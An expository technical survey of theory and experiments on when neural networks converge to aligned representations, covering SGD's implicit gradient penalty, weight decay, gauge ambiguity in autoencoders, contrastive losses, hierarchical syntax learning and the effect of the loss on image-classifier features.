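A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear between them. It can compute only linear functions, but many settings of its weights compute the same function, as in nonlinear networks. Ziyin and Chuang place such a network between two fixed matrices:

f(x) = M₂ W_D ⋯ W₂ W₁ M₁ x

Training changes only the matrices W₁ to W_D. M₁ and M₂ can be any invertible matrices and represent the earlier and later parts of a larger network. The target is y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is zero-mean noise. The noise is independent of x and affects every direction of the output.

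Two networks, A and B, learn this target from different versions of the data. Network A receives Z_A x and network B receives Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are any invertible matrices. This is a simple model of one network receiving photographs and another receiving their captions. The networks can also differ in their fixed matrices, depth, width and starting weights, provided every layer is at least as wide as the rank of V (the number of independent directions in V's output).

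Two layers are *aligned* if, for some constant c, every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

h_B(x)·h_B(x′) = c h_A(x)·h_A(x′)

The layers then differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall scale, so their mKNN and CKA scores are both 1. Ziyin and Chuang call this the "perfect" form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. That hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared representation.

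Most perfect solutions are not aligned. The squared loss depends only on the product of the weight matrices, so it is the same for every gauge of a hidden layer. A gauge T preserves alignment only if it is a rotation or reflection combined with an equal stretch in all directions. With two hidden units, T has four free parameters but only two if it must preserve alignment, so a randomly chosen T almost certainly breaks the alignment. All these solutions compute the same function, so a preference for simpler functions could not select the aligned ones.

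### How noisy steps select the aligned solutions

SGD behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Ziyin and Chuang study the minimisers of this modified loss as the step size approaches zero. In that limit, these are the global minimisers of the original loss at which the squared length of a single example's gradient is smallest on average.

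Label noise is essential here. At a global minimiser, the network's error on each example comes entirely from ε, so the individual gradients are not zero even though they average to zero. Without noise, every example would have a zero gradient at every global minimiser, so the penalty would be the same at all of them. Full-batch gradient descent has the same problem because it uses only the average gradient.

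Take a network with two trained layers and no fixed matrices, and let h = W₁x be its hidden representation. At a perfect solution, the average squared gradient is

4 ( E|ε|² · E|h|² + E|x|² · E|W₂ᵀε|² )

where x is the input as the network receives it. The first term comes from the gradient for W₂ and favours small activations. The second comes from the gradient for W₁ and favours small weights in W₂. There is a trade-off between them, because smaller activations require larger weights in W₂ to produce the same output.

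Suppose that x has two independent features, each with variance 1, and that the target is x plus noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. Network A receives (x₁, x₂). Network B receives (4x₁, x₂), as if someone had changed the units of the first feature. Let the hidden representation be (u₁x₁, u₂x₂), so that W₂ has to divide the two coordinates by u₁ and u₂. Writing s for E|x|², we get an average squared gradient of

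4 ( 2(u₁² + u₂²) + s(1/u₁² + 1/u₂²) )

with s = 2 for network A and s = 16 + 1 = 17 for network B. The minimum is at u₁ = u₂ = (s/2)^(1/4), which is 1 for network A and about 1.71 for network B. Their hidden representations are (x₁, x₂) and 1.71 · (x₁, x₂), which are aligned. The change of units affects only s, and s has the same effect on both coordinates.

### The main steps of the proof

The general proof starts with a single hidden unit. Multiplying its incoming weights by e^λ and dividing its outgoing weights by e^λ leaves the function unchanged. If the average squared gradients for those weights were G_in and G_out, their new sum is

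G_in e^(−2λ) + G_out e^(2λ)

This sum has a single minimum, where its two terms are equal. The incoming and outgoing gradients of every hidden unit must therefore balance at a minimiser of the modified loss.

Ziyin and Chuang repeat the argument for changes that mix pairs of hidden units, which gives a condition on the correlations between units. By the chain rule, each weight's gradient is an activation multiplied by an error signal. Because the noise is independent of the input, the averages of these two factors separate, and the condition becomes

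E[hhᵀ] = constant × E[ggᵀ]

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations h. In other words, the activations must vary together in the same pattern as their gradients.

Now let P be the whole map from the underlying data x to the hidden layer, including Z and M₁, and let Q be the whole map from the hidden layer to the output. A perfect solution has QP = V. With Σₓ and Σ_ε for the covariance matrices of the data and the noise, define P̄ = PΣₓ^(1/2) and Q̄ = Σ_ε^(1/2)Q. The two conditions are then

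Q̄P̄ = Σ_ε^(1/2) V Σₓ^(1/2) and P̄P̄ᵀ = constant × Q̄ᵀQ̄

The right-hand side of the first equation has a singular value decomposition FSG, in which S contains the singular values and F and G contain the corresponding output and input directions. Solving the equations gives

h(x) = c R √S G Σₓ^(−1/2) x

where R is an arbitrary rotation and c is a scale. Depth, layer number, Z, M₁ and M₂ can affect only c and R. Every hidden layer of network A is therefore aligned with every hidden layer of network B, and with the other hidden layers of network A.

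The formula also describes an abstraction. The factor Σₓ^(−1/2) removes correlations between input features and differences in their scale, and √S then weights each direction. Directions that do not help predict y have a singular value of zero, so every hidden layer drops them. The squared loss alone would have allowed the network to keep this information.

The proof identifies the minimisers of the modified loss but does not show that SGD reaches them. It also requires the error at the optimum to be independent of the input. If the true target were a curved function of x, the best linear fit would leave errors that depend on x, and Ziyin and Chuang note that alignment would then generally fail.

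### Experiments on alignment

*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) stated an earlier version of the theorem. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, tested it by training pairs of six-layer networks, with 128 units in each hidden layer, on MNIST images of handwritten digits. A random matrix scrambled the pixels for the second network. They compared the dot products between test images in every pair of layers and reported perfect alignment for both linear networks and networks with the tanh activation function. The layers were much less aligned with the raw images, so the result does not simply reflect similarities already present in the pixels. The experiment went beyond the theorem's premises by using Adam and, in one case, nonlinear networks.

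In a further experiment, pairs of two-layer ReLU networks learned to imitate a randomly generated network. Batch size made little difference to how closely the networks in each pair aligned. This fits the theory, because when the noise is independent, averaging over a batch shrinks the penalty at every global minimiser by about the same factor, so the same minimiser still has the lowest penalty. Alignment increased as the squared gradients fell, and was less closely related to the loss. Alignment disappeared with large weight decay, under both SGD and Adam.

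### Six ways to break alignment

According to Ziyin and Chuang, weight decay is one of six conditions that break perfect alignment. In the limit of small weight decay and no gradient penalty, training selects the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the two-feature example, a feature that arrives multiplied by z needs an incoming weight of u/z and an outgoing weight of 1/u. The sum of their squares, u²/z² + 1/u², is smallest when u² = z. Network A's hidden representation is therefore still (x₁, x₂), but network B's is (2x₁, x₂), and no rotation or overall scaling turns one into the other. This happens because weight decay penalizes the weights, which depend on the units of the input, whereas the gradient penalty depends on activations.

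When both influences are present, the solution lies between them. For a deep ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues proved that any two layers i and j satisfy

η (Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ (‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

at every local minimum of the modified loss. Here η is the step size, γ is the strength of weight decay and Gᵢ is the average squared gradient of layer i's weights. Without weight decay, the layers' gradients balance. As γ grows relative to η, the balance shifts from the gradients to the weights.

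Gradient flow breaks alignment because it has no finite steps and therefore no gradient penalty. A network that predicts w₂w₁x shows the difference. If its error on an example is r, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by exactly

1 − 4η²r²x²

Suppose x = 1 and noise keeps r at 0.5 or −0.5. With η = 0.01, each step removes 0.01% of the imbalance, so 10,000 steps remove about 63% of it. With η = 0.001, the same reduction takes a million steps, or ten times the training time (steps multiplied by η). Gradient flow removes none of it in any finite time. The order of the limits therefore matters, as Ziyin and Chuang emphasise. Their theorem assumes that training runs to its end before the step size approaches zero, while gradient flow takes the step size to zero first.

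Transforming the labels can also break alignment, even though transforming the inputs does not. In the two-feature example, suppose a network has to predict 3y₁ instead of y₁. Both the signal and the noise in that output triple, so the corresponding singular value grows from 1 to 9 and the hidden representation becomes proportional to (3x₁, x₂). The same would happen if the loss weighted squared errors on the first output nine times as heavily. In this model, changing the loss changes the representation even though the network makes the same predictions. Ziyin and Chuang noted in 2025 that nobody had yet confirmed this effect experimentally.

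Training can also stop at a saddle point or local minimum. A saddle point has zero gradient, but the loss still falls in some directions away from it. In deep linear networks, saddle points correspond to versions of V that leave out some of its directions. A network stuck at such a saddle point shares only part of its representation with a network that has learned all of V.

Alignment also fails if the two networks' data contain different information. Each network may receive features that the other lacks. For example, a video may include background noise that its transcript omits. If the labels depend on those features, the networks cannot represent the same things.

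The edge of stability prevents alignment when the aligned solution is too sharp. Ziyin and colleagues derived a formula for the total curvature at that solution, summed over all directions, in two-layer linear networks. In the two-feature example, the total curvature is about 2.3 times that of the flattest perfect solution when the noise in the two outputs has standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and about 18 times when they are 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the largest curvature is well above 2/η, so a large step size can prevent it from settling at the aligned solution.

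### When the starting weights determine the distances

Shi and colleagues studied a *linear autoencoder*, which compresses an input x into a shorter vector Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem does not cover this model, because the error is the part of the input that the autoencoder leaves out and therefore depends on the input. At minimum loss, the autoencoder keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Minimizing the loss does not fix the gauge of the compressed vector, so E can stretch each direction by any factor.

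Gradient flow determines that stretch from the starting weights. For a single direction, let e and w be the encoder and decoder weights, and let q be the slope of the loss with respect to their product ew. Then

de/dt = −qw and dw/dt = −qe

Both e² and w² change at the rate −2qew, so the imbalance a = e² − w² keeps its initial value. At a perfect solution ew = 1. The factor g = e², by which squared distances stretch, therefore satisfies g − 1/g = a, which gives

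g = (a + √(a² + 4)) / 2

With several directions, gradient flow preserves the imbalance matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW, and the same formula turns each of its eigenvalues into a stretch.

For example, suppose one run starts with imbalance eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5. Since √(1.5² + 4) = 2.5, its stretches are 2 and 0.5. A second run starts balanced, so its stretches are both 1. Take two inputs at offsets of (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) from an anchor, measured along the stretched directions. The first input is nearer the anchor in the balanced run, where the squared distances are 1 and 2.25, but the second is nearer in the unbalanced run, where they are 2 and 1.125. For inputs that vary equally in both directions, the CKA between these runs is about 0.86. If a third run had stretches of 0.5 and 2, its CKA with the first run would be only 0.47.

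More training data cannot remove this difference, because the imbalance comes from the starting weights. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the imbalance matrix has a continuous random distribution, two independent runs almost surely have a CKA below 1. They also bound the probability that the CKA is within any given distance of 1, and this bound does not depend on the training data. But two runs on the same data keep exactly the same directions of the input, so their representations contain the same information and differ only in which inputs are close together.

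Weight decay removes the ambiguity. If the data have variance v along a direction, weight decay of strength λ gives a stretch of 1 − λ/v. With λ = 0.1, directions with variances of 4 and 1 have stretches of 0.975 and 0.9 in every run. Tying the decoder to the encoder, so that W = Eᵀ, makes every stretch exactly 1. Small starting weights reduce the ambiguity because they make the initial imbalance small. Imbalances of 0.01 and −0.01 give stretches of about 1.005 and 0.995.

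Shi and colleagues also worked out when an input's nearest neighbours stay the same despite a difference in gauge. Suppose the relative stretch between two runs is at most κ times as large in one direction as in another. The k nearest neighbours are certain to stay the same if the squared distance to the (k+1)th is more than κ times the squared distance to the kth. In the example, κ is 4 and the ratio of squared distances is 2.25, so there is no guarantee. If the offset were (0, 2.1) instead of (0, 1.5), the ratio would be 4.41 and the first input would stay nearer. In most datasets the tenth and eleventh neighbours are at almost the same distance, so the guarantee is useful only when κ is within a few per cent of 1.

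### Why weight decay both breaks and secures agreement

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that weight decay breaks alignment, while Shi and colleagues conclude that it secures agreement. Shi and colleagues' runs all draw their data from one distribution, whereas Ziyin and Chuang's networks can receive different transformations of the data. The two-feature example is consistent with both results. With weight decay, every run of network A ends with the representation (x₁, x₂), up to a rotation, and every run of network B ends with (2x₁, x₂). Two runs on the same version of the data therefore agree, but a run of A and a run of B do not.

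The same conclusion follows from Ziyin and Chuang's general formula. When V and Z commute and are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, weight decay gives layer i of a network with D layers the representation

hᵢ(x) = V^(i/D) Z^(1 − i/D) x

up to a rotation. If two runs have the same Z and D, their corresponding layers agree. Otherwise they generally disagree, so weight decay can also prevent alignment between networks of different depths trained on the same data. In a two-layer network the hidden layer computes V^(1/2)x when Z is the identity, but in a three-layer network the first hidden layer computes V^(1/3)x.

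The difference matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns learners with different senses and architectures. Networks of one design trained repeatedly on one dataset can agree because they share a regulariser, even if networks of different designs have no tendency to converge. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem proves the more relevant kind of convergence, but it requires label noise, a linear target and negligible weight decay.

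### Tests of the gauge theorem

Shi and colleagues preregistered their main experiments, fixing their predictions and decision rules in advance. For the linear autoencoder, they compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several sample sizes from 256 upwards, and 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data. They compared each pair on nearest neighbours, squared distances relative to the average, and CKA. They called agreement reliable if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of agreeing pairs was above 90%.

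Without a regulariser, none of the 48 pairs agreed on any of the three measures at any finite sample size, and neither did any of the 500 pairs with infinite data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, pairs reliably agreed on all three from 2¹² (4,096) samples upwards. Contrary to one part of the prediction, the average disagreement without a regulariser at 2¹⁶ samples did not match its value for infinite data on relative distances or CKA.

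The main runs without a regulariser used a step size of 0.05, which changed the imbalance by a median of 53% during training, so they did not closely approximate gradient flow. Additional runs with a step size of 0.002 fitted the theory much better. The median ratio between the largest and smallest stretch was 4.66, and the theory predicted 4.67. Under weight decay, the median ratio was 1.0330, and the prediction was 1.0329.

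The results were less clear for networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Each network ended in two weight matrices, one that turned its features into nine coordinates and another that turned those coordinates into outputs. Networks with the same outputs can have different coordinates, because the second matrix can undo any invertible linear change to them. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues trained these matrices with momentum on 25,000 or 250,000 images and compared the coordinates in 96 pairs of runs per condition.

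With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on nearest neighbours and relative distances in both experiments. But several predictions about training without weight decay failed:

- Shi and colleagues expected disagreement on nearest neighbours at both sample sizes, but all 96 pairs agreed at 250,000 images. They acknowledge that this prediction went beyond their theorem, which is about CKA.
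- They expected small starting weights to make agreement on relative distances reliable at 250,000 images. Only 82 of the 96 pairs agreed, and their rule required 92.
- They expected reliable agreement on relative distances when gradient flow trained the two matrices from a balanced start. Only 20 pairs agreed with 25,000 images and 35 with 250,000.

Whether pairs agreed on relative distances also depended on the tolerance. In the second experiment, without weight decay, 5 of 96 pairs agreed at 250,000 images, but 95 would have agreed if the tolerance had been 7.8% larger.

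These results support the mechanism but suggest that its effect in trained networks is modest. Under gradient flow, the preserved imbalance increased the disagreement on relative distances by a little over half of that disagreement's standard deviation across pairs. Momentum had about five times the effect, and it produced an imbalance even from a balanced start. A theorem about gradient flow can therefore leave out the main cause of a gauge difference under ordinary training. Agreement on nearest neighbours is also more robust than suggested by the worst-case guarantee, which covered at most 4.7% of the inputs.

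### When two losses agree only on order

Different losses can also change distances when each has only one possible limit. Shi and colleagues compare InfoNCE with the *spectral contrastive loss*:

L = −2 E[h(x)·h(x⁺)] + E[(h(x)·h(x⁻))²]

where x⁺ is a positive for the input x and x⁻ is an unrelated input. Their model has a finite set of inputs, with a true similarity K(x, x′) equal to the dot product of two unit vectors. The probability of drawing x′ as the positive for x is proportional to P(x′) e^(K(x, x′)/t), where P(x′) is how common x′ is and t is a temperature. Any input can be the positive for any other, so the model satisfies the diversity condition. Shi and colleagues also assume that the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every anchor.

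Let r(x, x′) be how many times more likely x′ is as a positive for x than as a random draw. In this model, r is proportional to e^(K/t). InfoNCE leads to dot products that depend on the logarithm of r, which recovers K. Completing the square in the spectral loss turns it, apart from a constant, into the average of (h(x)·h(x′) − r(x, x′))² over random pairs. At its minimum, the dot products therefore equal r itself. After scaling every vector to length 1, the similarity is e^((K − 1)/t). If two inputs have a squared distance of d under InfoNCE, their squared distance under the spectral loss is

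2(1 − e^(−d/(2t)))

This function always increases with d, so both losses give the same order of distances. But it flattens out, so the ratios differ. With t = 0.5, three squared distances compare as follows:

| InfoNCE | Relative to the smallest | Spectral loss | Relative to the smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 2.20 |

As the samples grow, the two learners come to agree on every nearest neighbour, provided there are no ties, but their CKA approaches a value below 1. A low CKA here would not mean that they had learned different relations between the inputs. The loss affects only how similarity translates into distance. Lowering the InfoNCE temperature just multiplies all squared distances by the same factor.

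To test the theorem under its own assumptions, Shi and colleagues computed exact minimisers of both losses on simulated data. They counted two learners as agreeing only if both ranked all 28 distances between eight inputs in the same order. None of the 96 pairs agreed with up to 2²⁸ examples (about 270 million), but 94 did with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion). The theory had predicted 90% agreement at 2^33.75. With 2⁴⁰ examples, all 96 pairs agreed on the order, but none agreed on relative distances until the researchers corrected for the curved relationship between the two learners' distances. All nine main predictions held, though two secondary ones failed.

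The sample sizes are so large partly because distant inputs rarely occur together as a pair, and the information one example provides about their similarity falls exponentially with their squared distance. Exact agreement on the order of every distance is also hard to achieve, since a tiny error can swap two nearly equal distances.

The main prediction failed for networks trained on CIFAR-5m. With 500,000 images, the InfoNCE network and the spectral network in each of the 64 pairs differed even in their nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues fitted a linear relation between the two networks' distances, then the best increasing curve. The curve removed a median of only 15% of the discrepancy left by the linear fit, whereas the theorem predicts 100%.

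In this experiment, the spectral loss made training diverge at every step size Shi and colleagues tried, so they limited the length of the representation vectors. Every vector they evaluated was at the limit, whereas the theorem allows the lengths to vary freely. The experiment's failure therefore does not refute the theorem, but it gives no support for applying the theorem to networks trained on images.

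| Theorem | Premises | Conclusion | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment under SGD (Ziyin and Chuang) | Deep linear networks; linear target with independent label noise; global minimum of the modified loss as the step size approaches zero | All hidden layers match up to rotation and scale, even with differently coded inputs | Any of the six conditions above; errors that depend on the input |
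| Gradient flow (Shi and colleagues) | Linear autoencoder; training reaches a global minimum from random starting weights | CKA stays below 1, however much data there is | Finite steps and momentum change the imbalance |
| Weight decay or tied weights (Shi and colleagues) | Linear autoencoder; global minimum of the same loss; one data distribution | Distances agree as the samples grow | In deep linear networks, weight decay does not align differently coded inputs |
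| Nearest neighbours (Shi and colleagues) | Linear autoencoder; same sample; a large enough gap after the kth neighbour | Both runs have the same k nearest neighbours | Guarantee covered at most 4.7% of inputs in CIFAR-5m networks |
| InfoNCE and spectral loss (Shi and colleagues) | Finite set of inputs; balanced positives; exact minimisers; no tied distances | The order of distances agrees, but their ratios do not | All 64 pairs of CIFAR-5m networks disagreed on nearest neighbours |

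## Experiments that change the loss

Researchers can test whether the loss affects which abstraction a network learns by training one architecture on the same data with several losses. An informative design uses an *ambiguous training set*, in which two known rules always give the same answer, and then tests the networks on inputs where the rules disagree. For the network that labels cows, these inputs could be photographs of cows on sand. Accuracy on more data like the training set reveals little, because different rules may fit that data equally well.

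Several other differences can look like an effect of the loss. If networks train more slowly with one loss, stopping every run after the same number of steps compares an early stage of learning with a late one. Researchers may tune the step size for one loss and reuse it for the rest. Networks may also differ in their final accuracy on the original task. Some losses need a different architecture or use parts of the data that others ignore.

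### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliary verbs, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a learner could follow one of two rules. The *linear rule* moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Applying the hierarchical rule requires an abstraction, the grouping of words into phrases. Both rules move "does" in this sentence. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

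Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that transformers strongly preferred linear rules. But Murty and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers learned the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they fitted the training data perfectly. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the two groups had used different losses and tested whether this explained their conflicting results.

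They used five tasks: forming questions in English, forming questions in German, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing the past tense to the present, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. For each task except the last, the training set contained 50,000 sentences to transform and 50,000 to copy unchanged. The transformations fitted both the linear rule and the hierarchical rule. The copied sentences included the kinds used in the later test, so the networks had seen such sentences but had never had to transform them. On the 10,000 test sentences, the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule 100%. For questions, the score depends only on the first word.

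### Five losses on the same sentences

Ahuja and colleagues compared five losses, or training objectives:

- *Language modelling* predicts every word from the words before it, in both the original sentence and its transformed version.
- *Prefix language modelling* makes the same kind of prediction but counts only errors in the transformed version.
- *Sequence-to-sequence* training also counts only the transformed version, but one part of the network reads the original and another writes the output.
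- *Classification* predicts a single label, such as which auxiliary should start the question.
- *Cloze completion* fills in the auxiliaries at masked positions in the question.

Suppose that a sentence and its question together have 21 tokens, and the first 11 belong to the original sentence and a marker that requests a question. The language-modelling loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

with i running from 1 to 21. The prefix loss has exactly the same terms from i = 12 onwards and omits the other 11.

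Almost every network scored close to 100% on new ambiguous sentences. Only the networks trained with the language-modelling loss also scored well on all five tasks when tested on sentences where the rules give different answers. They averaged 76% on English questions over five random seeds, and some runs reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues also found that GRUs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, learned the hierarchical rule for questions with the language-modelling loss but not with the sequence-to-sequence loss.

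The two exceptions among the other losses were prefix language modelling, which did well on passives, and sequence-to-sequence training, which did well on changes of tense. However, Ahuja and colleagues suspected that the sequence-to-sequence networks had not learned the hierarchical rule.

The comparison between language modelling and prefix language modelling best isolates the effect of the loss, because the architecture can be identical. The sequence-to-sequence network had a different design and 25 million weights instead of 18 million. To check whether poor settings explained the failures, Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for the four other losses. No setting matched 76% on English questions. The closest was a 12-layer prefix model, which averaged 60%. Three of its five runs were perfect, so the other two must have scored about zero. On German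 questions and passives, some prefix models did as well as language models.

Predicting the original sentence therefore seems to make the hierarchical rule more likely, but it is not always necessary. Unequal training speed may still explain part of the gap. The language models reached perfect accuracy on ambiguous sentences long before they generalised hierarchically, and the checks on depth, width and heads did not test whether models trained with the other losses would also generalise hierarchically after more steps.

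### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside the language models. They removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and left the remaining weights unchanged. One partly trained model scored 30% on the sentences where the rules disagree. With one selection of heads it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% while still answering the ambiguous sentences perfectly.

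Subnetworks for both rules existed through most of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither subnetwork in untrained networks, so selecting heads was not enough to create them. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule.

Training on ambiguous data can thus produce two competing abstractions, and the learned behaviour depends on which one influences the output more. These tests used language models, so it is unclear how the other losses fail. A classifier might never form the hierarchical subnetwork, or might form one that has little effect.

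### A Bayesian explanation

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting every word favours the hierarchical rule because phrase structure is the simpler explanation of whole sentences, even though "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule for choosing one word. A language model has to account for the entire sentence, whereas a classifier only has to choose that word.

To test this idea, they compared grammars, which are sets of rules for generating sentences. A context-free grammar builds nested phrases and represents the hierarchical rule. A regular grammar adds words from left to right and represents the linear rule. By Bayes' rule, the score of a grammar G on data D is

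log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

The prior p(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, much as Solomonoff's prior is higher for shorter programs. The likelihood p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data D. The candidates also included a flat grammar, which lists every sentence type separately, and a one-state grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other.

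They applied this to the agreement task with two training sets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12. In the table, scores closer to zero are better, and the total is the prior plus the fit.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
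| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free one but needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the context-free grammar wins. Transformers trained on this set predicted the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar wins, and transformers scored about 50%, favoring neither rule. On the 120-type set, the context-free grammar beat the regular one under all 49 versions of the prior that Ahuja and colleagues tried.

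This is good evidence that the simplest account of the data can predict what a language model learns. It is weaker evidence about the loss, because the experiment varied the data and kept the loss fixed. The experiment also covered only two datasets from one task, and its results do not predict when prefix language modelling will succeed.

### Later tests of the same loss

Later experiments found that the language-modelling loss alone does not ensure that a network learns the hierarchical rule for questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept this loss fixed, varied the training sentences and trained 50 networks on each dataset. They focused on centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". None of the 50 networks learned the rule when the copying examples contained no such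 sentences, but the networks strongly favoured it when the copying examples were all centre-embedded.

The variety of the sentences also mattered. Networks memorised sentence structures and failed on others when the centre-embedded examples had fewer than five distinct structures. They reliably learned the hierarchical rule when there were at least 50. Between about 5 and 20, many runs switched back and forth between behaviours during training, although their accuracy on ambiguous sentences stayed stable.

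On mixed data, the runs that settled ended near either 0% or 100%, depending on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied this split with 80 seeds for each combination of model size and data mixture. Such variation makes averages over five runs unreliable. The prefix models with three perfect runs and two near zero averaged 60%, with a standard error of about 24 percentage points, which is larger than the 16-point gap between them and the language models, which averaged 76%. The evidence that the loss has an effect comes much more from the pattern across tasks and settings than from that one gap.

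DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, replicated only part of the original result. They used the language-modelling loss on similar tasks, with much smaller networks of about 200,000 weights. Ordinary transformers preferred the hierarchical rule for German questions and passives, but the linear rule for a version of the tense task in which every verb used a form of "do". On English questions, the transformers favoured the hierarchical rule's first word but gave the linear rule's complete question a higher probability. First-word accuracy can therefore overstate how fully a network has learned a rule, because the network can still make a mistake later in the sentence.

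DuSell and Cotterell then replaced one attention layer with a differentiable *stack*, a memory that retrieves the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases. On English questions, the best version gave the complete hierarchical answer an average probability of 32%, compared with typical results of 0% in earlier work. The rule a network learns therefore depends on the training sentences, the architecture and chance as well as the loss.

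### Image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy

In image classification, changing the loss can alter the representation considerably but leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tuned the settings and the stopping time separately for each loss.

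They measured *class separation* in the layer just before the output:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine. Complete neural collapse would give a value of 1.

To test how useful the representations were for other tasks, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each of eight other datasets. They also *fine-tuned* the networks, meaning they continued training all the weights on the new task. The table gives the results for Stanford Cars, a dataset with 196 classes of car.

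| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars, frozen (%) | Cars, fine-tuned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight decay on last layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 91.5 |
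| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Softmax cross-entropy is the standard loss. Most of the other losses modify it, for example by moving a little of the target probability to wrong classes (label smoothing), by penalising large output scores (logit penalty) or by scoring only the angle between vectors (cosine softmax). Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

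Differences in ImageNet accuracy do not explain the differences in scores on frozen networks. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax both reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but their scores on cars were 19.4 points apart. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.05 to 0.08, with nothing else changed, left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%.

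A loss that pulls together the representations of each class reduces the variation within the class, and other tasks may need that variation. If this explanation is right, high separation should help when the classes stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by using only 40,000 images to train new ImageNet classifiers on the frozen networks. The networks with greater class separation did substantially better. Slightly higher separation also helped on a pet dataset in which 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes.

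Measured by CKA, the losses produced similar representations through most of the network and differed consistently only in about the last third. Fine-tuning changes these late layers a lot, which helps explain why the differences on cars almost disappeared. Across all eight datasets, the fine-tuned averages ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%. The loss still had a clear effect on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where fine-tuned networks scored 63.4% after softmax cross-entropy but 56.9% after cosine softmax.

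Networks trained with the same loss were also more likely to give the same wrong answer on ImageNet than networks trained with different losses. But chance had a large effect too, since even the two most similar networks gave different answers on 13.9% of the validation images. When Kornblith and colleagues took the most common answer among the eight networks for each loss, the answers for even the two least similar losses, softmax cross-entropy and squared error, differed on only 11.5% of the images.

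Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiment made a similar comparison without labels, and their InfoNCE and spectral networks differed even in their nearest neighbours.

### Learned rules and geometry

The networks in the syntax experiments learned different rules, since they give different answers to the same new sentences. Matching their accuracy on ambiguous sentences doesn't remove this difference, because nearly all of them already scored close to 100%. Suitable settings can close the gap between language modelling and prefix language modelling on German questions and passives, but they do so by changing the learned rule, not merely by correcting for lower training accuracy.

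The results from the frozen image networks are harder to interpret. The networks' late layers may have lost information about cars, or may still contain it in directions with very little variation. A linear classifier trained with weight decay and limited data can neglect such directions, because using them requires large weights. In the second case, the loss has changed the geometry of the representation without removing the information. Good results after fine-tuning do not show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning can recover the information from earlier layers.

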